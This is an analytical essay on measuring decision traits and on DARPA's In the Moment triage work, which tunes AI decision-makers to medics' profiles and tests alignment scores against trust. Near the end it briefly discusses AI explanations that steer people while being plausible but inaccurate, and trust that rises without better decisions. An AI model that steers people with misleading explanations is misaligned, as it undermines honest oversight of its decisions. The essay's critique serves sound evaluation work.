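Cohn and colleagues' early internal test that included maximizing could have provided a first check, because its scenarios were set in deserts, jungles, cities and submarines. They report what they learned about scoring, but not whether people scored similarly relative to one another across environments. Even if people did, this might not show much. Mischel and Shoda warn against defining situations by place, because people respond to what a situation means to them. A medic may well decide the same way in a desert and a jungle, but differently when a casualty is a friend.

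If invariance fails, the engineers can use narrower attributes instead, such as how long the medic waits when a casualty is stable. Funder objects that narrow traits can always be divided further and explain little. Saying that someone dominates business meetings because she has a tendency to dominate business meetings is circular. That is a serious fault in a theory of personality, but the engineers only need a forecast, and a narrow attribute is likely to give a better one. However, narrow attributes require more questions. Cohn and colleagues estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario, more than they could ask in practice. If each kind of evacuation needed that many, separate settings for five kinds would take 150 to 250 probes from every medic.

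## Predictive validity: whether questionnaire scores forecast actual choices

Whether an attribute is broad or narrow, the medic's score on it is useless to the engineers unless it has predictive validity, meaning that it forecasts what she chooses. Convergent validity is how closely two measures meant to capture the same construct agree. Scores on two maximizing questionnaires could agree almost perfectly without predicting how long anyone searches. A correlation between a questionnaire and a laboratory task is evidence of both kinds of validity, because the task is both a second measure of the trait and a sample of behaviour.

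### Ninety-six police officers

Most research on maximizing concerns shopping, but Shortland, Thompson and Alison (2020), in *Police Perfection*, studied decisions more like the medic's. They gave Turner's Maximization Inventory to 96 senior officers from several British police forces, who averaged about 17 years of service. The officers then listened to recordings of five emergencies, three involving police and two involving soldiers. Each recording stopped twice so the officers could choose between two unattractive courses of action. The "approach" option was meant to improve the situation, and the "avoidance" option was meant to prevent further harm. The researchers timed how long each officer took to understand the situation, to choose and to commit to the choice, and the officers rated how hard the decisions were.

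The team expected maximizers to find the decisions harder, take longer and choose avoidance more often. Only the first prediction held in the whole sample. Each extra point on the inventory was associated with a 0.070-point rise in rated difficulty (p = 0.005). An officer one standard deviation (17 points) above the average inventory score therefore rated the decisions about 1.2 points harder, which is a third of a standard deviation in the difficulty ratings. Inventory scores were not significantly related to any of the times or to which option the officers chose.

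The link between officers' maximizing scores and how hard they found these decisions is partly circular, because the scores include answers about finding decisions hard. Twelve of the inventory's 34 statements are about this, such as "I am usually worried about making a wrong decision". The other 22, each rated from 1 to 6, can add up to at most 132, and one officer scored 172, so the total must include the difficulty statements. It must also include the ten satisficing statements, since the other 24 can add up to at most 144. Shortland and colleagues don't say whether they reversed the satisficing answers. If they didn't, officers raised their maximizing scores by agreeing with statements about satisficing.

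The study could easily have missed a modest effect on decision speed. Officers who scored one standard deviation above average took an estimated 1.2 seconds longer to commit to a decision, when the average was 14.4 seconds. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.1 seconds faster to 3.6 seconds slower.

The result for choices may reflect the measure more than maximizing. The researchers counted how many of each officer's ten decisions went one way, and the totals averaged 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.53. If every officer had decided at random, with a 45% chance of going that way each time, the standard deviation would have been 1.57. Unless nearly everyone chose the same option in some scenarios, the differences between officers' totals are mostly chance, and no trait could predict them.

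### Forty officers who had been soldiers

Shortland and colleagues also analysed the 40 officers with military experience separately. In this group, maximizing was not significantly related to difficulty (0.024 points per point on the inventory, compared with 0.099 among the other 56 officers). A gap of that size between two small groups could well be due to chance. But maximizing was related to what the officers with military experience chose, with a change of 0.027 decisions for each point on the inventory (p < 0.001).

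The direction of this result is unclear. The paper's method description defines a high score as more approach choices, but its tables label the same score "avoidance", and the researchers conclude that maximizers with military experience avoided less. If the definition is correct, they avoided more, as the researchers had predicted.

The p-value is also probably too small. Each officer has only one total, but the analysis has 390 data points, apparently because it counts each of the 39 totals ten times. With 39 officers and this much spread in their scores, the standard error of the 0.027 estimate should be about 0.015 rather than the reported 0.005. The result would then fall just short of significance.

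Military experience predicted officers' speed better than their maximizing scores did. Officers who had served took 6.9 seconds longer to assess the situation and then 5.7 seconds less to decide, though their average maximizing score was about the same as everyone else's. However, DARPA wants attributes that are separate from expertise.

### Nurses with three options

Tejeiro, Romero-Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *Maximization delays decision-making in acute care nursing*, ran a similar study with 153 Spanish nurses, using the seven-statement Dalal scale and four written cases, two of them about COVID-19 patients. The nurses could act immediately, wait for information that might be important ("delayed action"), or decline to act on their own ("non-action"). In one case, non-action meant staying with a woman until a supervisor was free, however long that took, and missing the next visits.

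Each extra point on the maximizing scale was associated with 0.445 more seconds before deciding (p = 0.034). The nurses' scores had a standard deviation of roughly 4.4 points, so a nurse one standard deviation above average took about two seconds longer. The median was 25 seconds, and the nursing cases took about ten seconds longer than the others. Nurses with higher scores also chose non-action more often (r = 0.21, or 4 percent shared variance). They did not choose delayed action significantly more often, although waiting for information is the option that looks most like maximizing. Maximizing was unrelated to how difficult the nurses found the cases or how confident they felt.

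Both positive results are fragile. The team tested maximizing against time, difficulty, confidence and three kinds of choice, and neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for six tests. The correlation with non-action also comes only from the 113 nurses who finished all four cases.

The two studies hardly disagree about speed, although only the nurse study found that maximizers were slower. One standard deviation of maximizing was associated with an extra 1.2 seconds among the police officers and 2 seconds among the nurses, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely. Only the police study found that maximizers had more difficulty with decisions. Tejeiro's team calls its result consistent with earlier findings that maximizers are slower and more avoidant, and cites the police study for this, but the police study found neither in its full sample.

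The findings about difficulty probably differ because of the questionnaires. The Dalal scale has no statements about difficulty, and Tejeiro and colleagues' later validation describes it as measuring the goal of choosing rather than the strategy. The link with difficulty disappeared without those statements, as one would expect if circularity had produced it. It may also have mattered that the nurses, unlike the officers, could leave the decision to someone else. Shortland's team also suggests that police training may teach people to override a wish to keep looking for alternatives when time is short.

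The officers had two options and the nurses had three, and neither study let them search for more, so a slow answer might mean careful comparison, worry or slow reading. Rim's card game is still the more relevant evidence for an AI that has to decide how many hospitals to contact. Its correlation of 0.32 comes from only 124 students, though, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.47.

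### Thirty-nine measures of risk

No one seems to have compared maximizing questionnaires with a large set of behavioural tasks. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) made this comparison for risk preference in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, with 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each participant spent a day completing 39 measures, and 109 participants repeated all of them six months later.

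The measures were of the same three kinds as in the 2025 review of long-running surveys: 22 propensity measures from questionnaires, eight frequency measures, and nine behavioural measures from eight tasks, seven of which paid real money. The table gives the average correlations, adjusted for age, sex and city.

| Kind of measure | With propensity | With frequency | With behavioural | Retest after six months |
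|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity (22) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Frequency (8) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Behavioural (9) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

People's self-reported attitudes to risk barely predicted their choices in the tasks. Results were also inconsistent from one task to another. When the team ranked all the participants on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages were almost the same as if the rankings had been random. In a second paper on the same data, Pedroni and colleagues examined only the tasks and called this inconsistency the "risk elicitation puzzle".

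Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor of risk preference, R, which explained much of the variation in several of the questionnaires and frequency measures but little or none in the tasks. People's scores on R correlated at 0.85 over the six months, higher than all but one of the other measures and factors.

Reported risk-taking in daily life also correlated more strongly with questionnaires (0.13) than with tasks (0.03). That comparison favours the questionnaires unfairly, because participants reported the frequencies themselves. They also reported their attitudes on the same day, so the correlation isn't strictly a forecast. However, Frey's team cites studies in which self-reported impulsivity and self-control predicted outcomes such as drug use, teenage pregnancy and financial security better than tasks did.

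### The same gap in self-control

*Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019), a Stanford study, found much the same for self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour for long-term goals. The researchers calculated 193 scores from 22 questionnaires and 37 tasks that 522 people completed online. They could not predict the task scores from the questionnaires or the questionnaire scores from the tasks. The questionnaires modestly predicted real-life outcomes, but the tasks largely did not. Here too, participants reported the outcomes themselves.

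Different questionnaires predicted different outcomes, and the team concluded that self-regulation is not a coherent construct. An engineer who wanted to tune an AI to someone's "self-control" would first have to specify which outcome she cared about.

Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, had 150 people repeat the battery after an average of 115 days. Their 2019 article reported high retest reliability for the questionnaires but not for the tasks. It attributed the difference to low variation between people on the tasks, which is the reliability paradox again in a much larger set of tasks.

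### How much of the gap is noise

Unreliable tasks are the obvious suspect, and Bagaïni and colleagues found the same weakness in risk tasks. But noise can account for only part of the gap. With Frey's average retest correlations as the reliabilities, the correlation of 0.06 between propensity and behavioural measures becomes

0.06 / √(0.68 × 0.46) ≈ 0.11

The same correction raises the correlation between tasks from 0.08 to about 0.17. Frey's team corrected every pair of measures separately, and the gap remained. They warn that such corrections can become extreme when a measure is very unreliable, so the exact values are not very trustworthy.

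Eisenberg's study combined 129 task scores into five factor scores, which were more reliable than the individual scores. If noise had been the main problem, the factor scores should have predicted outcomes much better than they did.

Better statistics can also recover much of the signal in task scores that look noisy. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* describes a set of tasks whose retest reliability was poor by traditional methods but good to excellent in nearly all cases with hierarchical Bayesian models. These models separate each person's tendency from trial-to-trial variation by estimating both together. If people's tendencies on the tasks are that stable, the weak relation between tasks and questionnaires needs another explanation.

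### What else the tasks measure

Tasks and questionnaires may measure different things, but the tasks don't seem to measure one common trait, because in Frey's data their results mostly don't agree with each other. The exception is a small group of tasks in which people choose between lotteries with stated odds. Results from these tasks share a factor.

More likely, each task measures a mixture of risk preference and whatever else the task requires, such as quick reactions in a simulated traffic situation or arithmetic in a lottery. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, examined this in two large datasets. People with better working memory or number skills described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. The tasks showed no such relation on average, but results differed widely between tasks,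 which the researchers attribute to how the tasks present the choices. For instance, if the risky lottery pays more on average, people who can work that out will choose it and look bold. In a task where the safe option pays more, the same people will look cautious.

Four of Eisenberg's five task factors also fit this account. They reflect how fast people process information, how much evidence they want before responding, how quickly they perceive and react, and how well they handle tasks that reward a strategy. Questionnaire items about giving in to temptation don't address any of these four. The fifth factor is about choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later.

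Frey and colleagues point out that the questionnaires agreed with each other without any payment. They accept, though, that the usual payments for the tasks may be too small to engage people, so people might show their real attitude to risk if the tasks paid more. Ralph Hertwig, a co-author of both risk studies, said in a press release carried by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that the tasks "don't assess risk preference across situations".

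### What people remember when they describe themselves

When the medic rates the statement "I never settle for second best", she probably thinks of several occasions when she did or didn't settle. Frey's team suggests that people answer questionnaires by recalling typical episodes from their own lives. A questionnaire score would then be a rough average over years of behaviour, while a task score records a single afternoon in an unusual situation. Epstein's argument about averages implies that the two will hardly correlate, even if both are accurate records of the same person.

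It also predicts a closer relation when researchers average over many tasks, and Frey's figures suggest there is one. If the average correlations in the table apply evenly and all run in the same direction, the total of the nine behavioural measures would correlate at about 0.29 with the total of the 22 propensity measures, compared with 0.06 for a single pair of measures.

Averaging over tasks has limits. When Frey's team combined several lotteries into one factor, the retest correlation hardly improved, and Eisenberg's combined task scores still did not predict outcomes in people's lives. Ten lotteries are all versions of one situation, so their average may describe how someone treats lotteries without describing how she drives or invests.

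People could also be consistently wrong about themselves. Two questionnaires would then agree, even years apart, because the answers to both reflect the same mistaken self-image. One way to check is to compare self-reports with reports from people who know them. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity studies in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with acquaintances' reports, while tasks correlated with those reports at only about 0.1. Acquaintances may have heard the person's stories about herself, but they have also watched her in many situations, so the agreement is hard to dismiss as self-deception.

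The best single explanation for why questionnaires forecast broad outcomes better than tasks do is probably that questionnaire answers average over a person's life. Much of the disagreement among tasks comes from the extra demands each one makes. Noise makes both the questionnaires' advantage and the disagreement among tasks look larger than they are.

### Asking the medic or watching her

Questionnaires did better at predicting things like drug use and money troubles, which build up over thousands of decisions. The AI has to match the medic on individual decisions, all of them about evacuations, so these results don't show that an army should always prefer questionnaires to observation.

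Suppose, as before, that her waiting times in any two evacuations correlate at 0.30. Watching two evacuations would forecast her waiting time in the next with a correlation of 0.37. The best result for a maximizing questionnaire is Rim's 0.32, for the total number of cards drawn over five games, so the correlation with a single decision would be lower. Two observed evacuations would probably forecast her next wait better than the questionnaire. If her evacuations were related as weakly as the situations at Newcomb's camp, watching five would give a correlation of only 0.25.

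The advantage depends on watching her do the job the AI will do. A substitute task may not work, because people's choices in one risk task were nearly useless for forecasting their choices in the next, although each was supposed to measure the same attribute. A test in which she picks between two hospitals on a screen, with both travel times shown, might mostly measure how fast she reads. To learn how long she searches, the researchers have to let her search, with hospitals answering one at a time and the casualty's condition changing while she waits.

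They should also try the test on a few dozen medics before building anyone's profile. Shortland's team based its scenarios on interviews with officers and soldiers, and even those scenarios seem to have distinguished poorly between the officers.

Narrow questions are still useful where observation is too slow or too dangerous. The medic and her colleagues could each report how long she kept looking in her last ten evacuations, which is closer to a frequency measure than to a statement about never settling. The engineers can leave out a maximizing questionnaire if it doesn't improve the forecast beyond those answers.

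## Alignment scores: how an AI is matched to a profile, and what the triage trials found

Researchers on In the Moment, DARPA's triage programme, built profiles mainly from medics' choices in simulated cases. They set an AI to match a profile and calculated an alignment score to measure the match. Then they showed people the decisions of various AIs and asked which AIs they would trust. If the score rises for reasons other than a better match, engineers can't learn much from a high score or from a link between scores and trust.

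### From a dozen answers to a curve

In Cohn and colleagues' version, each participant plays a combat medic and answers probes as events unfold. One probe shows two casualties and offers five courses of action. Treating the casualty more likely to survive suggests a high priority on saving the most lives, while treating the more critical one suggests a low priority. Experts give each of the twelve answers a numerical score on this attribute.

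Since the team could not ask the 30 to 50 probes it thought necessary, it asked fewer and smoothed the results into a curve, using a method called a kernel density estimate. The method puts a small hump over each score and adds up the humps:

f(x) = (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here n is the number of answers, xᵢ is the score of answer i, K is the shape of the hump (usually a bell curve) and h is its width. The overall curve is high where many of the person's answers have similar scores.

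A curve based on 12 answers contains no more information than the 12 answers, so smoothing can't replace the missing probes. Smoothing also blurs the answers. A common rule, found in the Silverman textbook that Cohn's team cites, sets h at 1.06 × SD × n^(−1/5). With 12 answers, that makes the curve almost 20 percent wider than the spread of the answers. If researchers smooth the AI's answers the same way, the two curves overlap more and the AI seems more similar to the medic than it is.

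### Setting the AI to a target

The trials used two kinds of AI. One was a language model that engineers steered with written instructions and selected examples, and the other looked up past cases.

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) had developed the instruction-based approach in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. They wrote 62 triage scenarios about six attributes, such as risk aversion and fairness, and labelled the possible answers as high or low on the relevant attribute. The instructions defined the attribute and described how someone high or low in it would act. Because the model's answers varied, the researchers asked each question ten times, five with instructions for the target level and five with instructions for the opposite level. An option gained a vote each time the model chose it under the target instructions and lost one each time the model chose it under the opposite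 instructions.

The best model in the 2024 test was Llama 2 13B, which is now several generations old. For low targets, it chose the matching answer 51 percent of the time without instructions, 76 percent with them and 86 percent with the voting. For high targets, the figures were 49, 80 and 83 percent. Newer models follow instructions better, but the voting still has a flaw. If one option is so clearly right that people at both ends of the attribute would choose it, it gets five votes for and five against, a total of zero, and a single stray vote for a worse option can beat it. This was very unlikely in the 2024 test, because the researchers wrote the answers to separate high from low, but it could happen often in ordinary triage, where medics agree about many casualties.

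*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, July 2025) compared several models on the same triage questions, using instructions but no voting. Without instructions, the models scored almost exactly 50 percent. We would expect this score from any model that ignores the target, since it gives the same answer for the high and low targets and is right for one of them. With instructions, average accuracy was between 66 and 75 percent. A larger version of Kaleido, a model trained to judge which human values bear on a situation, reached 83 percent.

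The team also asked the models to answer opinion surveys as members of an American demographic group would. The gains there were much smaller, and the largest model improved only from 58.6 to 58.8 percent on average. For people with incomes of $100,000 or more, that model's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent when it was given the target. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that predicting someone's answers may take several demographic attributes. The result suggests that an AI can follow its target and still match the medic less well if the target includes too little information about her.

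Several of the same researchers, who work at the software company Kitware, later stopped letting the language model make the choice. In the method that Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe, the model only rates each option on each attribute. It sees five similar examples with their ratings and has to write down a reason before giving a number. A simple formula then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target:

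distance = √((s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …)

where s is the option's rating on an attribute and t is the target. Engineers can inspect the ratings, and they can reuse them for any number of people by changing the target. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the same approach as part of the company's work on In the Moment.

The formula can make the AI exaggerate a moderate person's tendencies. Suppose the medic's target for searching for more casualties, rather than staying with the ones she has, is 0.6, and in each probe the model rates staying at 0.1 and searching at 0.9. Searching is always closer to 0.6, so the AI searches every time, although a medic with a score of 0.6 presumably stays in a good many cases. Probes with more varied options would reduce this problem, as would a formula that sometimes chose the second-closest option.

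### An insurance test with three invented customers

The AI that looks up past cases uses case-based reasoning, an older technique. It stores earlier decisions together with the attribute level of the person who made them. For each option in a new case, it finds the most similar stored decisions and averages their attribute levels. It then chooses the option whose average is closest to the target.

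*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) compared this case-based technique with the language models GPT-4 and GPT-5, which used the 2024 voting method. Each system chose from four health insurance plans for three invented customers. Alex avoids all risk (0.0), Brie is moderate (0.5) and Chad is highly tolerant of risk (1.0). The case-based AI and GPT-4 each matched the intended choice 89.2 percent of the time, and GPT-5 matched it 89.5 percent of the time.

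The language models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad but did worse for Brie, whom the case-based AI handled better. Mainali and colleagues suggest that Brie's moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without using the language of high or low tolerance. The way they built the scale may be another reason. *Decision-Maker Alignment* (Sen, Weber and colleagues, 2025) produced the data by extending an existing insurance dataset. Its invented customers were high or low on two attributes, risk tolerance and the wish for a wide choice of services. Mainali's team placed the four combinations on a single scale of risk tolerance, at 0.01, 0.34, 0.67 and 1.0, so the middle of the scale seems to depend partly on how much choice a customer wants. The case-based AI could learn this pattern from 5,000 training examples, whereas the language models had only a description of someone moderate about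 risk.

If so, this is another case of the jingle fallacy, in which two qualities share one name. No real customer took part, so the 89 percent result shows only that the AIs could recover a rule the researchers had put into the data.

### Scoring the match

Cohn and colleagues compare the AI's curve with the person's by using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Lin defined in 1991. It measures how far two distributions, P and Q, are from their average, M:

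M = (P + Q) / 2

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x) / M(x))

The sum runs over all possible answers x, and an integral replaces the sum for smooth curves. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits and ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no overlap.

Suppose the medic answers 12 probes with two options each and chooses option A in 8 of them. A week later, she answers 12 similar probes and chooses A in 5. P is 0.667 for A and 0.333 for B, Q is 0.417 and 0.583, and M is 0.542 and 0.458. The first sum is 0.0466 and the second is 0.0452, so the divergence is their average, about 0.046 bits. This divergence could have arisen by chance. If her true chance of choosing A was the same both times, her two counts of A would differ by three or more about 30 percent of the time.

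How large 0.046 seems depends on how researchers convert it to a score. Subtracting it from 1 gives 0.95, but some analysts take the square root first, which gives 0.79. Cohn and colleagues don't give the conversion they used, so a score of 0.8 from their trials is hard to interpret on its own.

Comparing the noise with the real differences between people is a better guide. Suppose medics' true chances of choosing A average one half, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The table shows roughly how reliable their scores would be and how far two sets of answers would diverge.

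| Probes in each set | Reliability | Same medic twice | Two different medics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.07 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.03 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.01 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.01 bits | 0.04 bits |

Noise makes up about half of the average divergence between two medics with 12 probes, and about two thirds with six. These shares depend on how much medics differ, but they show why the team wanted 30 to 50 probes.

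The score has another weakness that more probes would not fix. It compares distributions of answers, which don't show which answer was given in which case. If the medic and the AI each choose A in 8 of the same 12 probes, the divergence is zero and the match looks perfect, but they could disagree on as many as 8 of the 12. Engineers should therefore also count the probes on which the two agree.

### SoarTech's trials

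Most of Cohn's team works at Soar Technology (SoarTech), a defence contractor. The team's 2025 paper covers about a year of trials. In the first, ten people, some with no medical training, answered 28 probes in three triage scenarios. Their answers clustered on three attributes: willingness to deny care, concern for quality of life and concern for the mission. The team took this as a sign of distinct decision styles. But clustering methods produce groups from almost any data, and the researchers don't report retesting the ten people to see whether they fell into the same groups.

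The next test was the small internal one, which covered the attributes of maximization, orthodoxy and sacred values. The researchers first gave each AI a single number as its alignment target. The scores fell between about 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale up to 1, even for AIs whose decisions were designed to be ideally aligned. Those AIs should have scored near 1, so their low scores pointed to a problem with the scoring.

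Cohn and colleagues don't explain the narrow range of scores. One likely cause is that a single choice can't match a moderate target. If the target is 0.6 and every choice counts as 0 or 1, even the closest choice is 0.4 away. Using distributions as targets widened the range, and the team used them from then on. But a wider range is useful only if well-matched AIs score highest, since random noise would also spread the scores out.

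The researchers then ran a fuller rehearsal with 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. They tested two attributes, saving the most lives and preferring patients who would recover with a good quality of life. Participants worked through cases on a screen and in virtual reality. They also rated how much they trusted an unnamed decision-maker after each block of its decisions. The alignment scores did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

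This result is weak evidence against a link. With about 12 probes per attribute, much of each score was probably noise, which makes any real link look weaker. The researchers also concluded that the scenarios left people unsure how to apply their own priorities.

The third study made three changes at once. It cut each scenario to six probes, used a new method to fit curves to small numbers of answers, and showed participants each casualty's TRISS score, a summary of injury severity. This time, alignment on saving the most lives predicted trust and willingness to delegate. The results for alignment on quality of life were weak or inconsistent.

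Because everything changed together, it is impossible to tell which change helped. Doctors use TRISS to estimate a patient's chance of survival, which is what someone who wants to save the most lives needs to know. It is much less useful for predicting how well the patient will live afterwards. The cue may therefore have made one attribute easier to act on and to recognize in someone else's decisions, while helping little with the other. The paper doesn't report how many people took part in this study.

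### The recalculated scores

After quality of life had failed, the team developed a new way to score people and applied it to the same trial. A larger calibration group answered both simple trade-off questions and the realistic probes, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how likely each choice was at each level of an attribute. They could then infer a new participant's level from their choices.

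Suppose 90 percent of people who care strongly about quality of life choose a certain patient, but so do 60 percent of people who don't. Choosing that patient is only weak evidence that someone cares strongly. In another probe the shares are 50 and 10 percent, so the corresponding choice is five times as likely from someone who cares strongly. An expert assigning fixed scores might count the two choices equally, but the calibration method gives the second more weight. With the calibrated scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

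The method is sensible and is based on the same idea as item response theory, which Rim's team used to examine the maximizing scales. The researchers also derived the new scores from people's choices, not their trust ratings, so they did not adjust the scores until the trust results came out as expected.

But the researchers looked for a new method because the old one had given a disappointing result, and they tested it on the same data. If researchers would have stopped at the first method that succeeded, its success is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance. If three independent scoring methods each had a 5 percent chance of finding a link that wasn't there, the chance that at least one would do so is 14 percent. Methods applied to the same answers are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but the researchers also had other choices to make, which could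 raise it. The recalculation is a good reason to run another trial with the calibration method fixed beforehand. Until someone does, the result for saving the most lives is the better supported of the two, though it comes from a single study.

A suitable trial may already have taken place. In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's tools with medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, the trial covered quality and quantity of life, but the announcement contains no results.

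### Sixty-four military medics

The programme's separate evaluation team reports stronger results. The slides by McVay and colleagues are undated but probably come from 2025, because they describe matching an AI to several attributes at once and still present cyber defence as a future step. Kitware lists matching to several attributes among the aims of the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025.

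The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and reports results for 64. It measured four attributes, all narrower than maximizing: "Search or Stay", and how much a person puts their own safety first, favours members of their own unit, and favours patients who were not to blame for what happened. Each participant answered probes and then saw decisions by an AI set to a profile close to their own, one set to a profile far from their own, and one with no target, called the baseline. Participants rated their trust in each.

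When the AIs were matched on one attribute, alignment correlated with trust at 0.22, based on 189 ratings from 63 people. When they were matched on several, the correlation was 0.23, based on 256 ratings from 64 people. Both results are statistically significant, but alignment and trust share only about 5 percent of their variance. The researchers also deliberately included the best and worst matches available, which favoured a larger correlation. It would probably be smaller between AIs that differed less.

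In the other main result, which sounds far more impressive, participants who had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time. The two findings are compatible, because some people give everyone high ratings and others trust nobody much. Such differences weaken a correlation across people but don't matter when each person compares two AIs. A medic who rates the aligned AI 5 and the baseline 4 makes the same choice as a colleague who rates them 2 and 1.

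Medics had to delegate to one AI or another, so the 85 percent figure measures preference between AIs, not the share of people willing to hand over a decision. Kitware's accounts differ on this. Its first account describes the second phase's goal as raising the preference for aligned over baseline systems from 60 to 85 percent. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same figures as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI.

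The baseline AI was also untuned, rather than set to the average medic. McVay and colleagues report that the gap in alignment between the aligned and baseline AIs was larger than the variation in people's attribute scores. If medics differ less from each other than from the untuned AI, an AI with a single setting for everybody might have won most of those choices too. The trial would need a fourth AI, set to the group's average, to show how much the personal profile added.

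The programme's researchers have also begun to publish this work more formally. Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented a four-page paper, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, in May 2025. A journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, followed in October, and its title states the same positive conclusion.

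### Does measuring narrower attributes solve the problem?

Using attributes such as "Search or Stay" instead of maximizing answers part of the objection to personality scores. Researchers define each attribute by the choice they care about and measure it in the kind of case the AI will handle, so they don't have to show that shopping and triage involve the same trait.

The evaluation team also checked whether the forecast works outside the probes. It put people in a virtual-reality scene where they could move and act freely, and reports that their earlier answers predicted the order in which they treated casualties, whom they evacuated, how they tagged them, and how they responded to a threat. This is the right sort of test, and most research on maximizing has nothing like it. But the slides list the effects without their sizes, which engineers would need to know.

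A twelve-choice test is about as subject to chance when it measures a narrow attribute, such as concern for one's own unit, as when it measures maximizing. Neither Cohn's paper nor McVay's slides give a retest correlation, and Cohn and colleagues leave how profiles change over time to future research. The medics' moral priorities may also waver, as people's kidney choices did. Researchers could learn a good deal without a new trial by splitting each medic's probes in half and correlating the scores from the two halves.

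Using narrow attributes also means giving up some of the programme's original ambition. If attributes were independent of any one field, as Cohn's team assumes, the army could measure a person once and use the profile anywhere. The second phase extends the work to cybersecurity, where people trade off keeping data secret, accurate and available. A medic's tendency to favour casualties from her own unit is probably a poor predictor of how she would make those trade-offs. Narrow attributes make measurement more manageable within a field, but each new field is likely to need its own attributes, probes and calibration group.

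### Whether trust is a sign of a good decision

People in these trials may simply have trusted decision-makers who did what they would have done. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, also within In the Moment. They gave four triage cases to 263 civilians with no medical training, then showed them an artificial decision-maker's choices in four similar cases. Alignment was 1 if its choice corresponded to the participant's and 0 if it was the opposite, so the study used no profile or attributes.

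Trust correlated with this simple agreement at 0.15 among participants recruited on Reddit and 0.22 among those from a paid online panel. In an analysis that accounted for repeated ratings by the same people, agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. Explanations of the decisions had no statistically significant effect. The correlations are about the same size as McVay's, but the comparison is rough because the participants, who were civilians, and the tasks differed from McVay's. The medics' trust may therefore have depended on agreeing with the choices they saw rather than on recognizing a shared decision style.

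People can agree with bad decisions, so matching a medic's choices doesn't make an AI's choices good, though the match may be enough for an engineer, whether or not the medic recognizes her own priorities in them. The civilians had no training in triage, yet they put more trust in decision-makers who matched them. A medic who underestimates internal bleeding would presumably find an AI that does the same reasonable. Cohn and colleagues describe a moral version of the problem, in which an AI tuned to someone with a strong concern for quality of life gives less care to patients with severe disabilities. For that reason, they want personal settings to stay within medical doctrine.

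The AI can be checked for factual errors, such as misjudging who is likely to survive, overlooking a treatment or sending a helicopter to the wrong place. A medic has good reason to care about these errors whatever her priorities are. DARPA could reply that triage has no right answer, but that is true only of choices between defensible priorities, such as saving two lives now or giving one patient a better recovery.

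*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* makes this argument formally. Whether to delegate should depend on how well the AI's values match the person's, how accurate its beliefs are and what it can do that the person can't. In a particular setting, delegating can be the best choice even when their values differ a lot. An AI that weighs lives a little differently from the medic but reads vital signs much better might make decisions she would prefer if she could see the outcomes. In a trial that measured only trust, she might reject it for making unfamiliar choices.

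Trust can also rise without any improvement in the decisions. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn that explanations written to match a person's own criteria can steer her, even when they are plausible but inaccurate. The medics in the SoarTech and British trials did not know they were judging an AI, so their opinions of machines did not affect the ratings. In the field they would know, and Smith and colleagues cite conflicting studies on whether knowing makes people more or less willing to delegate moral decisions.

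*From Talk to Triage*, an essay in favour of tuning AI to particular people and situations, proposes judging an AI by its values and actions as well as by people's trust. Researchers could add such a check to the existing trials with little extra work, by including some probes where doctors agree on the answer and having the aligned AI make a few medical mistakes on them. If medics stopped trusting the AI after the mistakes, their trust would partly reflect its competence. If they trusted it as much as before because it shared their priorities elsewhere, a high trust rating would be a reason to supervise the AI more closely.

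## Noise ceilings: what language-model copies of individuals show

An alignment score of 0.8 could be nearly perfect or rather poor, depending on the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model can reach given that people don't always repeat their own answers. The triage teams have not published a noise ceiling, but researchers who use language models to imitate particular people have estimated theirs by asking those people the same questions twice. These imitations, called "digital twins", are usually ordinary language models with a long description of the person in their instructions.

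### Dividing by the retest

The usual practice is to divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the model predicts / share of answers the person repeats

If people repeat 80 percent of their answers and the copies predict 68 percent, normalized accuracy is 0.85. This does not mean that the copies reach 85 percent of the best possible accuracy.

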